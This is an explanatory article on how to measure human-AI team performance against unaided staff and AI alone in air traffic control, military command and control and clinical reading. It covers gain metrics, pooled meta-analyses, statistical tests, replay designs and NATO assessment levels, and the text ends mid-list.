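# Measuring human-AI team performance against unaided human performance in safety-critical operations

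## The three conditions and the terms used to compare them

Human-AI team evaluation measures how trained people perform a task with the help of an AI system, compared with how they perform it without that help and how the AI performs it alone. Air traffic organisations, armed forces, nuclear operators and hospitals need these comparisons when deciding whether to bring a system into service.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) faced such a decision in 2026. On 21 September it began limited use of an AI planning tool, SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories), in the airspace around Washington, D.C. The tool takes in about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths and traffic flow, and suggests routes that avoid congestion. It is used by traffic managers, who plan the flow of flights across the whole airspace. The head of the company that built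 it insists in KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* (2026) that these managers decide whether to accept each recommendation. By 12 November SMART covered all 22 of the FAA's en route centres, according to Ryan's *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (2026).

Members of Congress wanted to know what evidence justified the expansion, which by their account came 50 days into a planned 90-day validation period. At a hearing on 1 December, one of them pressed the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, for the benchmarks that would show the tool was ready. According to MeriTalk's *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation*, Bedford named no specific benchmark. He described a storm that moved faster than the FAA's weather picture showed and forced nineteen flights bound for Reagan National Airport to divert, and he said SMART's forecasts could have helped planners find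 routes around it. He may be right, but the storm happened once, and the planners dealt with it without the tool. To learn whether planners do better with SMART, the FAA would have to compare similar planners on similar days, some with the tool and some without, and score the results by the same rule.

### The three conditions

In the *unaided condition*, trained people do the task with their usual tools, including software, but without the AI under test. For example, the FAA's *Section 10. Team Position Responsibilities*, part of its rules for air traffic controllers, lists planning with a decision-support program called EDST among one team member's duties. A controller in the unaided condition would keep EDST, the radar and the telephone lines, because the comparison is meant to measure what the new system adds to them.

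In the *AI-alone condition*, evaluators score the AI's output without human correction. They can do this without putting the AI in charge of anything. For example, they could give SMART the data from a past storm and fly the routes it recommends in a simulator. Even a live trial in which people make every decision can yield some information about the AI alone. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) calculate upper and lower limits on the difference between an algorithm's decisions and a judge's, using a design in which only the judge decides.

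Some tools have no meaningful AI-alone condition. A display that highlights busy airspace, for example, produces no plan to score against the managers' plans. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, gives human learning as another example, because a chess engine has no score when the outcome is how much a player has learned. In such cases, evaluators can still measure whether people do better with the tool, but they cannot claim that the combination beats both the human alone and the AI alone.

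In the *joint condition*, people and the AI do the task together, as they would in service. How they work together needs as much care as the choice of AI, because "human-AI team" is a loose term. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, point to one study in which a person and a face-recognition system admit staff to a building, and another in which two people and an AI fly a photographic reconnaissance mission. Both are called human-AI teams, but a result from one may have little bearing on the other. A description of the joint condition should therefore state who acts first, who can overrule whom, and how information passes between them.

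The joint answer may also differ from both separate answers. For example, a traffic manager who had planned to send a flight north of a storm may decide to hold it on the ground after seeing the AI propose a route to the south. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) allows for this in its formal definition when there are more than two possible answers. Evaluators therefore cannot calculate the joint score from the other two sets of answers and have to run the joint condition.

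### The two gains

Write H for the average score in the unaided condition, A for the average in the AI-alone condition and J for the average in the joint condition. Then:

- Gain over the human = J − H
- Gain over the AI = J − A

Suppose that evaluators put 100 planning cases through each condition and mark every answer right or wrong. The unaided staff get 70 right, the AI alone gets 80, and the staff with the AI get 78. The gain over the human is 78 − 70 = 8 percentage points, and the gain over the AI is 78 − 80 = −2 points. These scores support a vendor's claim that "AI helps", but not the claim that "the team is best". Which gain should decide the matter depends on whether the AI could in practice do the work without people.

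Subtracting one gain from the other removes J and leaves A − H, here 10 points. Most AI benchmarks that compare a system with people report this difference. Comparing the AI with the staff therefore gives the difference between the two gains but not the size of either. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *Position* that testing an AI by itself measures something different from testing how much more effectively a person can reach a goal with it. Without the AI-alone condition, the team's gain over the human is known but its gain over the AI is not. If the human alone scores 70 and the team scores 78, the team gains 8 points over the human, but it could be 2 points worse than the AI (if the AI alone scores 80) or 4 points better (if the AI alone scores 74).

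Researchers use several names for these quantities. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, call a positive gain over the human "human augmentation", a positive gain over the AI "AI augmentation", and the two together "synergy". Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, measure synergy as the joint score minus the better of the human-alone and AI-alone scores, which in the example is 78 − 80, or −2. They also divide each difference by the spread of the scores, so that they can pool experiments that used different scales, and reverse the sign for measures such as completion time, where less is better. For an operations room, the raw difference in minutes or percentage points is more useful. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that putting speed and accuracy on a common scale does not make a gain in one worth the same as a gain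 in the other.

All of these calculations require a *reference standard*, the answer or outcome that evaluators treat as correct. For a medical scan, it may be the result of a later biopsy or a panel's agreed verdict. A reference standard is harder to find for operational decisions, because people see only the consequences of what they chose. Once a manager has rerouted a flight, nobody can observe how it would have fared on its original path. Ben-Michael and colleagues face the same problem with court decisions, because when a judge demands cash bail, no one can observe how the defendant would have behaved if released without it.

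*Reliance* is the acceptance of the AI's advice by the operator, the trained person who does the task. Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting right advice. In the example, the AI was right 80 times and the staff using it were right 78 times, so they must have given wrong answers in some cases where the AI was right. The number of such cases cannot be determined from the averages, because the staff may also have corrected some of the AI's mistakes.

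### Command and control

Much of this work is *command and control* (C2), which means directing people and resources towards a goal by understanding the situation, deciding what to do, giving orders and correcting course. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, use the US military's definition, under which a designated commander exercises authority over assigned forces to accomplish a mission. They separate command, which sets the intent and the starting conditions, from control, which changes those conditions as events unfold. Their account does not specify who or what performs each function, so evaluators can use it to describe an AI that has taken over part of the work.

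An air battle-management crew is a military example. Its commander may intend to keep hostile aircraft away from a port until a convoy has unloaded. The crew watches the radar picture, assigns fighters to patrols and sends tankers to refuel them. When two fighters turn back with engine trouble, someone has to notice the gap, choose which other patrol to thin out, give the order and check that the replacements arrive. A *course of action* is a proposed plan for closing the gap, with its steps and the resources each step needs. AI planning tools produce courses of action. In one scenario Richard and colleagues describe, a system receives a campaign objective from commanders, passes questions about supply, strikes and intelligence collection to specialised subordinate programs, combines their answers into courses of action, and revises these unprompted as the situation changes.

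Civilian air traffic control has the same elements, except that there is no enemy. The FAA divides its airspace into sectors, and one small team handles each. The controller at the radar position talks to the aircraft and keeps them apart. A radar associate plans ahead and arranges the transfer of flights to and from neighbouring sectors, and in busy periods a coordinator may join them. Under FAA rules, the tasks are the same whether one, two or three people are working, and the whole team is responsible for the sector's safe and efficient operation. It therefore makes sense to score the sector's traffic rather than each controller, and to keep staffing equal in the unaided and joint conditions. If the joint condition had an extra controller as well as the AI, nobody could tell which of them had produced the gain. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which uses air traffic control as a worked example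 of human oversight, gives the outcomes as whether aircraft land safely and on time, and whether a continuous flow of traffic becomes a manageable sequence.

The *quality of command and control* is how well a crew or a sector team performs these functions, scored by set criteria such as timeliness, the validity of plans and adaptation to change. *Likeness to human behaviour* is how closely an AI's choices or manner match those of people, whether or not the choices are good. An AI could propose an arrival sequence that no controller would have thought of but that still brings every aircraft in safely and on time. An AI that copied controllers perfectly would also copy their mistakes.

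### What makes an operation safety-critical

IEEE's *Safety Critical* applies the term to systems, functions or components whose failure could directly cause death, serious injury, significant property damage or major environmental harm. A safety-critical operation is one that contains such functions. Separating aircraft is plainly such a function, but the status of SMART is less clear. According to FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace*, its purpose is to cut delays and cancellations, not to improve safety, and the FAA keeps it apart from the systems controllers use to separate aircraft. Yet the routes traffic managers choose affect how many aircraft a sector team must handle at once, so an evaluation that counted only delays could miss a change in the controllers' workload. In WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026),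 the controllers' union told NPR that it had not helped design or test SMART and could not speak to its effect on the workforce.

Serious failures are rare in such work, so a trial of ordinary size will usually contain none. If unaided staff make a disastrous error once in 10,000 cases, about 99 out of 100 trials of 100 cases each will contain no such error. If an AI doubled the error rate, about 98 would still contain none. Evaluators therefore have to create *off-nominal events*, which are situations outside normal operation such as an equipment failure, an emergency or a fault in the AI, rather than wait years for them to occur.

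Errors also differ in severity. According to NDIA slides, the US military's system-safety standard rates each risk by severity category and probability level, and the top severity category includes death and losses above $10 million. A count of right answers does not measure severity. Suppose that the AI's 20 wrong answers in the earlier example are 18 delays and two dangerously close approaches between aircraft, while the team's 22 wrong answers are all delays. By the count, the team is two points worse than the AI. If one dangerous approach weighs as much as 50 delays, the AI's errors are equivalent to 118 delays and the team's to 22. The team ranks ahead whenever a dangerous approach weighs more than two delays, so evaluators should decide how to weight errors before they see the results.

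Time is also limited. A sound route is useless if it arrives after the flight has entered the storm, and in the joint condition the operator uses some of the available time to read the AI's proposal and decide whether to believe it. Scores should reflect what the team had decided by the deadline, even if a better plan appeared on the screen a minute later.

Finally, a person is accountable for the outcome. The team is responsible for a sector, but the FAA's *Air Traffic Control* (2014), an earlier edition of the controllers' rules, added that the team concept was not meant to hold the whole team accountable for one member's action after an accident. A commander, controller or physician who accepts an AI's advice remains accountable for the decision. In many operations, the AI-alone condition is therefore used only for measurement, and no one intends to run the service that way. Accountability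 may also change how people treat advice. A bad decision in a simulator harms no one, so evaluators cannot assume that operators will accept or reject the AI's proposals there as they would on duty.

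## Choosing the comparison that answers the decision

The same three scores can support opposite decisions. In the earlier planning example, the team scored 8 points above the unaided staff and 2 points below the AI alone. The 8-point gain is a good reason to adopt the AI if people must stay in charge. But if the organisation could hand the work to the AI, the scores give it no reason to keep the staff involved. Evaluators therefore need to establish which of the three ways of working the organisation could adopt.

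| Decision | Ways of working open to the organisation | Comparison needed |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to add a tool to work that people must direct | Unaided, joint | Gain over the human |
| Whether to keep people in work the AI could do | AI alone, joint | Gain over the AI |
| How to organise work when any arrangement is allowed | Unaided, AI alone, joint | Both gains |

The options can change. A hospital whose regulator requires a radiologist's signature today may later get permission to let the AI clear the simplest scans by itself. Its evaluators will then need scores for the AI working alone, which they may not have collected.

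### Adding a tool where people must stay in charge

When law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, the AI-alone score measures an option that isn't available. In such cases, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, accept the team's improvement over the human alone as a useful measure, although they think most people expect a human-AI team to beat both of its members. An FAA manager choosing between SMART and the old tools wants to know whether traffic flows better with SMART. If so, the manager can adopt it even though the planners may ignore some of its good advice.

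Kulveit and colleagues' *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* makes a broader case for scoring the team. It argues that benchmarks steer research, so when researchers score AI systems alone against people, developers build replacements for people and neglect the abilities a colleague needs, such as asking a clarifying question or admitting uncertainty. It also cites Bansal and colleagues, who found that making an AI as accurate as possible by itself can lower the team's performance, because people struggle to predict how a complex model will behave. That finding matters more to someone buying a system than the argument about research incentives, because it means the most accurate AI on the market may not be the best one to put beside a controller.

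Kulveit and colleagues propose three groups of measures:

- *Task performance*: the quality and novelty of the results, the time and resources spent, and how stable performance is when conditions change.
- *Outcomes for the person*: their experience of the system, what they learn, their mental effort, how appropriately they rely on the AI, and their sense of control.
- *Fluency of collaboration*: the effort spent on communication, shared understanding, responsiveness to the partner's needs, and recovery from mistakes.

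They would weight these measures differently for different kinds of work. When an AI recommends and a person decides, they prioritize the quality of the person's overrides. When an AI acts and a person supervises, they look first at how many errors the person detects and how long the person stays attentive. But they offer no rule for trading one measure against another, and a team could communicate smoothly while letting aircraft get too close. In a safety-critical operation, the decision has to rest on task performance, and the other measures can help explain that performance.

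Because trials with people are slow and expensive, Kulveit and colleagues divide evaluation into three tiers. Developers first test the AI by itself, which is cheap and screens out weak systems. They then test it with a substitute for the human partner, such as a model trained on records of human behaviour. In the third tier, they test systems close to deployment with real participants. Kulveit and colleagues warn that current substitutes probably under-represent fatigue, emotion and biases in judgement. These are among the main reasons a crew differs between the start and end of a night shift, so a decision to deploy an AI in safety-critical work requires trials with real participants.

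The AI-alone condition is worth running even where people must stay in charge, because it shows how far the team falls short of the AI it uses. That shortfall is one disadvantage of keeping people in charge, and better training or a better display might reduce it.

### Keeping people in work the AI could do

Frank Kendall, a former Secretary of the US Air Force, told a meeting at the Mitchell Institute for Aerospace Studies in July 2026 that machines can outperform human operators in some situations, and that people should then step aside and let the AI act (Stassis, 2026, *‘Let the AI do it’*). He said this should happen only if testing has given commanders confidence in the system and the system does better than a person at their best. His example was an F-16 fighter that an AI had flown with him aboard. *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* (Copp, 2024)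 describes the aircraft pursuing a crewed jet at more than 550 miles an hour.

The case for letting the AI act without approval is strongest when there is little time to decide. In close air combat, a pilot who has to approve each turn uses up some of the time in which the turn would work. Requiring approval may therefore make the result worse, however good the pilot's judgement is. An air force that keeps this requirement for reassurance should know how many more engagements it loses as a result.

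A flight like Kendall's can show that an AI is capable of flying the aircraft, but to compare it with pilots, evaluators would need many engagements flown by each. His condition also compares the AI only with the pilot, not with the two working together. Suppose a pilot at their best wins 70 engagements in 100 and the AI wins 80, which meets his condition. If the pilot and the AI together win 85, removing the pilot means five fewer wins, but if together they win 78, it means two more. Evaluators can distinguish these cases only by testing the pilot and the AI together.

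A comparison between the human-AI team and the AI alone should include off-nominal events. The usual reason for keeping a person alongside a capable AI is that the person will notice when the AI is wrong or faces a situation it wasn't built for. If the test contains only routine cases, the person has little chance to contribute, and the team's gain over the AI alone will look smaller than it would be in service.

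### Why separate scores do not give the joint score

Organisations would save a lot of money if they could calculate the team's score from separate tests of the AI and the staff. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, comes close to doing this. He objects to a laboratory-safety benchmark whose developers judged current AI models unsafe to deploy because none identified more than 70% of hazards. Radpour points out that safety engineers value a check for what it adds to existing checks. He calculates that a researcher who catches 80% of hazards and an AI that catches 70% will together catch 94%.

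The calculation assumes that the AI's misses are independent of the person's. Out of 100 hazards, the person misses 20. If the AI misses 30% of those 20, just as it misses 30% of hazards in general, both miss the same six and at least one of them catches the other 94. Without that assumption, the two could together catch anywhere from 80% to 100% of the hazards. The total stays at 80% if the AI's 30 misses include all 20 of the person's, because the AI then adds nothing, and it reaches 100% if the AI catches everything the person misses.

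Radpour recognises that the benefit depends on the person's and the AI's errors being only weakly related. He expects an AI adviser's errors to be largely unrelated to human lapses of attention, because a language model does not get tired or used to cutting corners. That is a good reason to expect independence when people miss hazards through fatigue, but some hazards are hard for both people and AI. Suppose that half the hazards are easy, with the person catching 95% and the AI 90%, and half are hard, with the person catching 65% and the AI 50%. Their averages are still 80% and 70%. Even if their misses are independent within each half, both miss the same nine hazards in every 100, and the share caught by at least one of them falls from 94% to 91%.

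All of these figures also assume that the person acts on every correct alert and works as carefully as before. If the misses are independent but the person acts on only half of the alerts about hazards they had missed, the team catches 87%. If the person also becomes less careful because they have the AI, and their own detection rate falls from 80% to 70%, the team catches 80.5%, barely more than the 80% the person catches alone. The team's rate could fall below 80% if the person started to dismiss hazards because the AI had not flagged them.

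False alarms make it harder to act on every alert. Radpour treats them as an inconvenience compared with a missed hazard, which is fair for one alarm, but the checks add up over a shift. Suppose a shift contains 1,000 situations, of which 20 are hazardous. If the AI flags 14 of the hazards and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless situations, it raises 63 alerts, 49 of them false. The operator would have caught about 11 of those 14 hazards without the AI, so checking all 63 alerts catches about three more. In an operations room, the time spent on those checks comes out of other work.

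The calculation is even less reliable when the task is to choose an answer, because the team has to decide which member to believe. Vaccaro and colleagues describe experiments by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same design for several tasks. In classifying bird images, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 81%, and people with the AI 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was also right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%. At least one of the two must therefore have been right on at least 73% of the hotel reviews, but the team was right on only 69%.

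Radpour is right that an AI can be worse than a person and still improve the person's work, as it did with the birds. A pass mark for the AI alone is therefore a poor way to judge it as an extra safety check. His best evidence is a clinical study he cites, which measured the joint result and found that diagnostic errors fell from 22% to 12% when clinicians used AI support. The 94%, by contrast, is a projection and could be too high or too low.

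### What pooled experiments have found

The 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues is the best-known attempt to measure both gains across many tasks. It draws 370 effect sizes (differences scaled by the spread of the scores) from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that scored people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the teams outperformed people alone by 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74) but did worse than the better of the human or the AI by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

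In decision tasks, where participants chose from a fixed set of options, the teams performed worse than their better member, by an effect size of 0.27. In creation tasks, such as writing text or making images, they outperformed that member by 0.19, but this estimate used only 34 effect sizes and had a confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.48. The difference between the two task types was statistically significant, although the gain in creation tasks was not. Command and control includes both kinds of work. Drafting a course of action is closer to creation, and choosing which patrol to thin out is a decision. The average for either task type may not carry over to an operations room.

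Which of the two was better alone mattered more. The team beat both by 0.46 where people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 where the AI was better. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. The results give Kendall's argument some support, since people on average worsened performance when the AI was better than they were. But the participants included crowdworkers and students as well as doctors, and the results varied so much between experiments that the average is a weak guide to any particular system.

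The review mostly covers older AI that did not generate text or images. For *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro and colleagues used AI agents to find and analyse newer experiments with generative AI, and by October 2026 they had 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. The pattern was much the same. Teams outperformed people alone by an effect size of 0.53, but did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone by 0.35. This gap shrank to 0.20 when the researchers removed experiments with unusual results.

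The second figure comes from 171 effect sizes in 54 experiments, far fewer than the 451 experiments behind the gain over the human. Most of the research therefore cannot help an organisation that is free to use the AI alone. The larger figure has a weakness too, because smaller experiments tended to report larger gains, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. The researchers also checked a sample of only 30 papers at each stage of the automated process.

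Both syntheses examined which features of the work were associated with better results. In *AutoAnalysis*, teams did better when people and the AI handled different parts of the task. The 2024 review had found only three experiments that assigned the parts in advance, too few to support a conclusion. In *AutoAnalysis*, teams also gained more over people alone when the AI explained its output, whereas explanations had made no significant difference in the 2024 review. Because the experiments differed in many other ways, these comparisons suggest designs to test but do not show what caused the improvement.

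Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think the 2024 result is too pessimistic because participants had so little chance to learn. They re-examined all 74 papers behind the review. The typical study had one session, about 30 trials, no practice and no feedback on whether answers were right. Only ten papers included conditions with feedback. In those conditions, teams beat their better member by 0.12 on average, compared with a loss of 0.17 without feedback, but neither figure was clearly different from zero.

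The contrast was sharper when the AI explained its advice. Teams given explanations but no feedback lost by 0.31, while teams given both gained 0.30, although the second figure rests on 24 effect sizes and its interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the studies varied feedback within a single experiment, so Berger and colleagues call for experiments that do. Their argument is plausible for trained operators, who may use a system for months. But it depends on prompt and accurate feedback, and a traffic manager rarely learns what would have happened on a route they didn't choose.

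### Requiring both gains

An organisation that can choose freely among the three ways of working should prefer the team only if it beats both alternatives. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, turn this into a statistical test. The organisation first sets the smallest improvement it requires over each alternative. It then keeps the team only if:

- J − H is greater than the improvement required over the human, and
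- J − A is greater than the improvement required over the AI.

Either threshold can be zero, or higher if the team costs more to run. In the planning example, a manager might require the team to beat the staff by at least 3 points, to cover the cost of the software, and to beat the AI by any margin. The team meets the first requirement because it scores 8 points above the staff, but it fails the second because it scores 2 points below the AI.

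Chance affects measured gains, so Khosravi and Huo apply the rule to a lower bound for each gain. This bound is the estimate minus 1.645 times its standard error, which measures how far the estimate is likely to be off by chance. If the true gain is no greater than the threshold, the bound will exceed the threshold at most about 5% of the time. The team passes only if both bounds exceed their thresholds.

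Evaluators who require the team to beat both the human and the AI do not need to make each test stricter to correct for running two. Suppose that the team is truly no better than the AI. The evaluators would wrongly declare that it beats both only if it passed the comparison with the AI by luck, and the chance of that is at most 5%. Requiring it to pass the comparison with the human as well cannot raise that chance. Statisticians call this an *intersection–union test*. The evaluators would need the correction if they claimed success whenever either gain passed, because each test would then be another opportunity for a lucky result.

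Requiring both comparisons to succeed makes real improvements harder to confirm. If each comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a gain and the two are independent, both will succeed only 64% of the time. A failed test may mean that the team is worse than one of the alternatives, or only that the evaluators had too little data.

Khosravi and Huo applied the rule to two published studies, one on chest X-rays and the other on melanoma, a skin cancer. In both, clinicians judged the same cases with and without AI. Each clinician and each model gave a probability that the patient had the condition, and the score was 1 minus the squared error. A clinician who gives 60% to a patient who does have melanoma scores 1 − 0.4² = 0.84. Standard errors are in brackets.

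| Setting | Gain over the clinician | Gain over the AI | Judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays, design 2, patient history withheld | +0.0056 (0.0026) | −0.0175 (0.0055) | 1,980 |
| X-rays, design 2, patient history shown | +0.0024 (0.0031) | −0.0143 (0.0063) | 1,977 |
| X-rays, design 3, patient history withheld | +0.0185 (0.0073) | −0.0246 (0.0091) | 875 |
| X-rays, design 3, patient history shown | +0.0106 (0.0076) | −0.0157 (0.0073) | 875 |
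| Melanoma, AI without explanations | +0.0836 (0.0107) | −0.0206 (0.0108) | 1,508 |
| Melanoma, AI with explanations | +0.0713 (0.0107) | −0.0328 (0.0108) | 1,508 |

In all six settings, clinicians with the AI did better on average than clinicians alone and worse than the AI alone. The lower bound for the gain over the clinician was above zero in four settings. The size of the gain varied widely. The largest melanoma gain is equivalent to raising the probability given to a true case from 60% to about 72%, while the first X-ray gain would raise it to about 61%.

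The losses to the AI range from about 1.9 to 3.2 standard errors, so Khosravi and Huo overstate them by calling them far larger than their standard errors. The direction is consistent across settings, but some individual results are fairly close. Some clinicians also saw the same case more than once, and their first reading may have influenced the next. These were reader studies, in which no patient's treatment depended on the answer.

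A coding benchmark gave the opposite result. The AI alone solved 0.67% of the problems, people alone solved 18.89%, and people working with the AI solved 31.11%. The team therefore scored about 12 percentage points higher than people alone and 30 higher than the AI alone. But the benchmark's developers designed it for collaboration, so it shows that a team can beat both, but not how often that happens in ordinary work. Khosravi and Huo could not run their test on it because the available scores are overall averages, which don't show how each task would have gone in all three conditions.

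### Replaying deployed work without the AI or without the human

Once a system is in service, the organisation sees only the results that people and the system produce together. If traffic managers use SMART in every storm, nobody knows how well they would have done without it. To find out, the FAA could *replay* a past storm in a simulator with planners who had not worked on that storm and did not have SMART. It could also replay the storm with SMART's recommendations and no planner. Each replay takes staff time or computing, so Khosravi and Huo ask which tasks an organisation should replay, and in which condition, when it cannot replay them all.

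TEAM-DESIGN begins with a pilot in which evaluators run a separate set of tasks in all three conditions. The pilot gives a rough estimate of each gain and shows how well the evaluators can predict the missing results from what they already know about a task, such as the severity of the storm. They then assign every other task one probability of being replayed without the AI and another of being replayed without the human, and draw at random to decide which replays to run. A task may get both replays, one or neither.

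For each task and each comparison, they calculate an estimated gain:

- Estimated gain = T − m − (R ÷ q) × (Y − m)

Here T is the team's actual result, m is the predicted result for the missing condition, and q is the probability of a replay. R is 1 if the replay took place and 0 otherwise, and Y is its result. Suppose the team handled a storm successfully, so T = 1, and the evaluators predict that planners without the AI succeed in 70% of such storms, so m = 0.7. With no replay, the estimated gain is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. If the chance of a replay was 20% and the unaided planners succeed in the replay, the estimate becomes 0.3 − 5 × 0.3 = −1.2. If they fail, it becomes 0.3 + 5 × 0.7 = 3.8.

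Each of these figures means little by itself, but their average over many tasks is correct even when the prediction is wrong. If unaided planners really succeed in 90% of such storms, the true gain is 0.1. The evaluators will get 0.3 in the 80% of cases with no replay, −1.2 in 18% and 3.8 in 2%, which averages to 0.1. A bad prediction makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. The correction works only if the evaluators set the replay probabilities before they see any replay results, record them, and use them to select storms at random. It would fail if supervisors picked the storms they found interesting.

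The replay probability for each task comes from a second formula:

- q = √(λ × s ÷ (η × d² × c)), kept between a small minimum and 1

In this formula, s is the expected squared error of the evaluators' prediction of the missing result, c is the cost of the replay, and d is the distance between the pilot's estimate of the gain and the threshold it has to pass. A small constant keeps d from reaching zero, so that estimates very close to the threshold don't take up most of the budget. λ sets the relative weight of the two comparisons, and η adjusts the total to fit the budget. With the other terms held fixed, a replay that costs four times as much happens half as often, and a result that is harder to predict gets more replays.

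The distance d connects the method to the decision. If the team is far better than the AI but only slightly better than the unaided staff, more evidence about the AI will not help much. The budget should go to replays with unaided staff, because that comparison needs the most data to settle. Khosravi and Huo prove that, if the true values were known, their formula would make the harder comparison as easy to settle as the budget allows. In practice, the values are estimates from the pilot.

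They tested the method in simulations with 3,000 tasks, where the team was truly better than both alternatives. They compared it with uniform replay, which spreads the budget evenly, and with Neyman allocation, a standard sampling method that accounts for predictability and cost but not the distance to the threshold. The table gives the share of simulated evaluations that correctly found the team better than both alternatives.

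| Simulated situation | TEAM-DESIGN | Neyman allocation | Uniform replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One comparison much harder than the other | 77.1% | 65.1% | 65.8% |
| Both comparisons about equally hard | 39.1% | 44.4% | 43.7% |
| Replays with people cost five times as much | 57.9% | 54.1% | 45.2% |

When the team was no better than one of the two alternatives, TEAM-DESIGN wrongly classified the team as better than both in fewer than 4% of simulations, even when Khosravi and Huo deliberately gave it misleading pilot data.

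The method does worse than both simpler ones when the two comparisons are about equally hard, because random error in the pilot can lead it to spend too much of the budget on one of them. A larger pilot narrows the gap. The method's advantage over Neyman allocation nearly disappears when replays with people cost ten times as much as replays with the AI (37.6% against 37.0%), and replays with a full crew in a simulator could easily exceed that ratio. With only 1,000 tasks, all three methods succeed about 30% to 33% of the time.

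Khosravi and Huo also tried the method on data built from the chest X-ray study, after shifting the average scores so that the gain over the AI was small and hard to confirm. With a fifth of the full replay budget, the typical error in estimating that gain was 0.0104, against 0.0157 for Neyman allocation. The gain was only about 0.01, so even the smaller error was too large to reliably distinguish it from zero. Even replaying every case confirmed both gains in only 9% of runs.

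These comparisons leave the pilot's runs out of the replay budget. In the main simulations, the budget covered about 1,200 replays, while the pilot of 500 tasks needed another 1,000 runs without the AI or without the human. An air traffic organisation that could run 500 storms through all three conditions might learn enough from those results to make its decision.

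## Scoring the quality of command and control

The comparisons so far used scores that are easy to interpret, such as the share of right answers or the number of engagements won. But a battle-management crew or a sector team makes many linked decisions in an hour, few of which have a single right answer. To compare such teams with and without an AI, evaluators must decide what good control means and how to measure it, then apply the same measurements to every condition.

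The *NATO Code of Best Practice for C2 Assessment* (2002) is the standard military guide to assessing command and control (C2). A NATO research group wrote it, and the US Department of Defense's Command and Control Research Program (CCRP) published it. The group concluded that no single measure captures how effective C2 is, and recommended measuring at five levels, from the properties of the equipment to the effect on policy.

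### One tool at five levels

The crew from the earlier example is protecting a port while a convoy unloads. Two fighters turn back with engine trouble, and an AI planning tool proposes which other patrol to thin out. The table shows what evaluators could measure at each level.

| Level | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensional parameters | Physical properties of the system | Number of aircraft the tool can track at once |
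| Measures of performance | How the system itself behaves | Seconds the tool takes to produce a course of action |
| Measures of C2 effectiveness | What the system does for C2 in its operational setting | Minutes from the engine trouble to a valid order |
| Measures of force effectiveness | How well the force carries out its mission | Minutes the patrol stays below strength; hostile aircraft that reach the port |
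| Measures of policy effectiveness | Political and social results | Whether the population gets the supplies it needs |

A large gain at one level can almost disappear at the next. Suppose the unaided crew takes six minutes to draft a plan and one minute to check it. With the tool, drafting takes 20 seconds, but the crew then spends five minutes checking a plan it did not write. Drafting is 18 times faster, yet the order goes out only 1 minute 40 seconds sooner. If the replacement fighters need 20 minutes to reach the gap, the patrol is short for about 25 minutes instead of 27. That helps the port only if a hostile aircraft would have come through in the time saved.

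A vendor is likely to quote the drafting time, because the lower levels are easy to measure precisely. CCRP advises analysts to choose a rough estimate of something important over an exact measurement of something unimportant. For a decision about adopting a tool, that means measuring both C2 effectiveness and force effectiveness. The force's results matter more to commanders, but they also depend on the weapons, the weather and the enemy, so evaluators need both levels to tell whether better control contributed to a better result.

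The policy level came later than the other four, when NATO forces were doing more peacekeeping and disaster relief. A simulator trial can rarely measure it, but NATO's experience in Bosnia shows that the measurements that matter can change during an operation. Analysts there first tracked how many heavy weapons were in agreed storage sites. Once the armed forces had separated, they turned to roadblocks and ethnic harassment, and later to signs that ordinary life was returning. The meaning of a measurement can also reverse. For example, a rise in arrests may be good news early in an operation but bad news later. In any trial, evaluators should therefore write down which measurements count in each phase of a scenario, and whether a rise in each is good or bad.

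### What makes a decision good

NATO's later *Exploring New Command and Control Concepts and Capabilities* (2006) presents a model of C2 with more than 300 variables, nine of which describe the quality of a decision. The table turns these nine into questions about the crew's order to move fighters from one patrol to another. It mostly follows the definitions in *C2 Conceptual Reference Model Version 2.0*, in which Eggenhofer-Rehart, Barath and colleagues revised the model.

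| Variable | Question about the order |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Is it precise enough for the pilots who have to carry it out? |
| Completeness | Does it cover every unit involved, the whole period, and what to do if a tanker is late? |
| Consistency | Does it fit the crew's earlier decisions and understanding? |
| Correctness | Does it match the facts, such as where the aircraft are and how much fuel they have? |
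| Currency | How long did the crew take to decide? |
| Precision | How detailed is it? |
| Relevance | Does it matter to the task at hand? |
| Timeliness | Did the decision come soon enough to be useful? |
| Uncertainty | How much remains that the crew cannot know or predict? |

NATO meant the variables as a checklist for analysts to pick from to suit their problem. Adding up all nine scores would count some faults twice, since a slow decision loses points for both currency and timeliness. A higher score is also not always better. A very detailed order scores high on precision, but a pilot who needs only a heading and an altitude will take longer to read it.

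Decisions sit in the middle of what NATO calls a value chain, which runs from information through awareness and understanding to decisions, actions and effects. Richard and colleagues list eight criteria of effective C2 along much the same path:

- *Information quality*: the operational picture is accurate, complete and relevant.
- *Situational awareness*: the commander's knowledge of the situation is accurate and up to date.
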